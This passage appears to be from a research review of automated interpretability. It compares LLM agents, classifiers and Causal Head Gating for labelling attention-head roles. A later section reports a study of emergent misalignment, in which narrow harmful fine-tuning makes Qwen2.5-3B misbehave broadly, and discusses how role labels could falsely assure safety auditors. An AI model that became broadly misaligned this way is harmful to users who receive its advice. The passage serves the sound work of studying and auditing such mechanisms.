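These accuracies are less impressive next to a simple baseline. Each role belongs to only one type of component, so labeling every MLP block a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen did only slightly better, and Claude did 15 percentage points better.

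The three stronger models usually proposed functions that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing those proposals. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests in a sample that people rated, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often checked only part of the proposal. Some descriptions were also partly wrong. One agent correctly found that a head computes the share of tokens so far that are "x", but wrongly added that the head attends mainly to those tokens. It attends evenly to all the tokens so far.

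Khan and colleagues then tested the agents on ten components involved in adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's, even though Gemini had the highest description score on the small models. Gemini often treated a signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it. Ten components are a small sample, but the result suggests that success on InterpBench may not predict success on real language models. Stronger models have come out since, so current agents may do better.

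### Starting afresh or reusing a classifier

An agent can recognise a role that no classifier was trained to find, and it can revise its hypothesis after a test. In Llama-3-8B, the Claude agent first proposed that head 16.1 was a main route carrying the third number to the end of the prompt. Removing the head did no harm, so the agent proposed that it was a backup. It then removed head 16.1 together with two other heads, and accuracy fell further than when only the other two were removed, as expected for a backup.

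Agents have weaknesses that a numerical classifier doesn't share. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the IOI circuit's heads and roles from memory, so an agent may seem to discover a role it only remembers. The agent also used its experimental results, since its accuracy fell when they replaced most of those results with noise. Its answers varied considerably between runs. On six published circuits, the agent did no better overall than a model given a fixed set of experimental results in a single prompt.

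The 79% accuracy also can't be compared with a classifier's accuracy on a whole model, because Khan and colleagues gave the agent only components already known to matter. The agent never had to find six name movers among 1,024 heads.

The two approaches could work together, with the detector flagging heads for the agent to examine. Claude's API cost in the benchmark was about $0.91 per component. At that price, examining all 1,024 heads would cost about $930, compared with about $52 for the 57 heads flagged by the hypothetical detector. Running experiments on a large model would cost extra. But the agent would have to reject false alarms reliably. If it wrongly confirmed one in five of the 51, it would produce about ten wrong labels alongside five or six correct ones.

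### Labelling heads as helping or hindering

Nam and colleagues test only whether a head helps with a task, without assigning it a specific role. Their method, Causal Head Gating, multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then adjusts the gates to make the model predict the right answers. A gate might end up at 1 because changing it makes no difference, so they fit the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once towards 0.

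| Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Facilitating |
| Low | Low | Interfering |
| High | Low | Irrelevant |

Fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, so researchers can repeat it on each new model instead of relying on the labels to transfer. But the labels don't show what a head computes, since a previous-token head and a name mover could both be labeled "facilitating" on IOI.

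The labels also depend on which other heads are active. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each model and task. On syntax questions in Llama-3.2-1B, 72% of heads were facilitating in at least one fit but only 1.2% in all ten. On maths, the figures were 81% and 38%. This suggests that different sets of heads can do the same task, so a head that is necessary in one set may be irrelevant in another.

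Nam and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.99 between the head scores of four Llama 3 models. Some of these models have different numbers of heads, so the correlation must be between the overall distributions of scores rather than between matching heads. It shows that similar shares of heads help or hinder in each model, but we can't infer from this whether a role classifier would transfer.

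Causal Head Gating could still be a useful check on a role classifier. A head that has a name mover's signature but is irrelevant to IOI in all ten fits needs a closer look before anyone relies on the label.

### Cheaper safety audits or false assurance?

If harmful behaviour depended on the same roles in many models, safety auditors could look for those roles first instead of starting over with each release. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) provides some support for this. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful advice makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, then looked for the attention heads that contributed most to the change.

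Three heads ranked in the top five of 368 in all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Before | After replacing the top five | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
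| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

An auditor could reasonably check these five heads first in another fine-tuned copy of the same model. But the heads have the same numbers in all three copies because the copies started from the same weights. The experiment doesn't show that a classifier could find corresponding heads in Llama. It also used only nine prompts. More than half of the medical model's misaligned answers remained after the replacement, so an audit limited to these heads would have missed much of the problem.

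Relying on role labels is risky because unnoticed errors could make an unsafe model look safe. Suppose a model has six heads with a role linked to harmful behaviour, and a classifier finds none of them. If the classifier missed each head independently 5% of the time, the chance of missing all six would be about one in 64 million. But this calculation leaves out the most worrying kind of error, where a shift in the role's signature could push all six heads below the classifier's threshold together.

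Haklay and colleagues warn that flawed evaluations of automated interpretability could lead to overconfident conclusions about how trustworthy these systems are. For auditors, a missed role is worse than a false alarm, because causal tests can correct a false alarm, but nobody tests a head the classifier didn't flag. Role labels are therefore useful for deciding which heads to examine first, but they can't yet support the conclusion that a harmful mechanism is absent. Nobody has measured how often the classifiers miss harmful roles in models they weren't built on.
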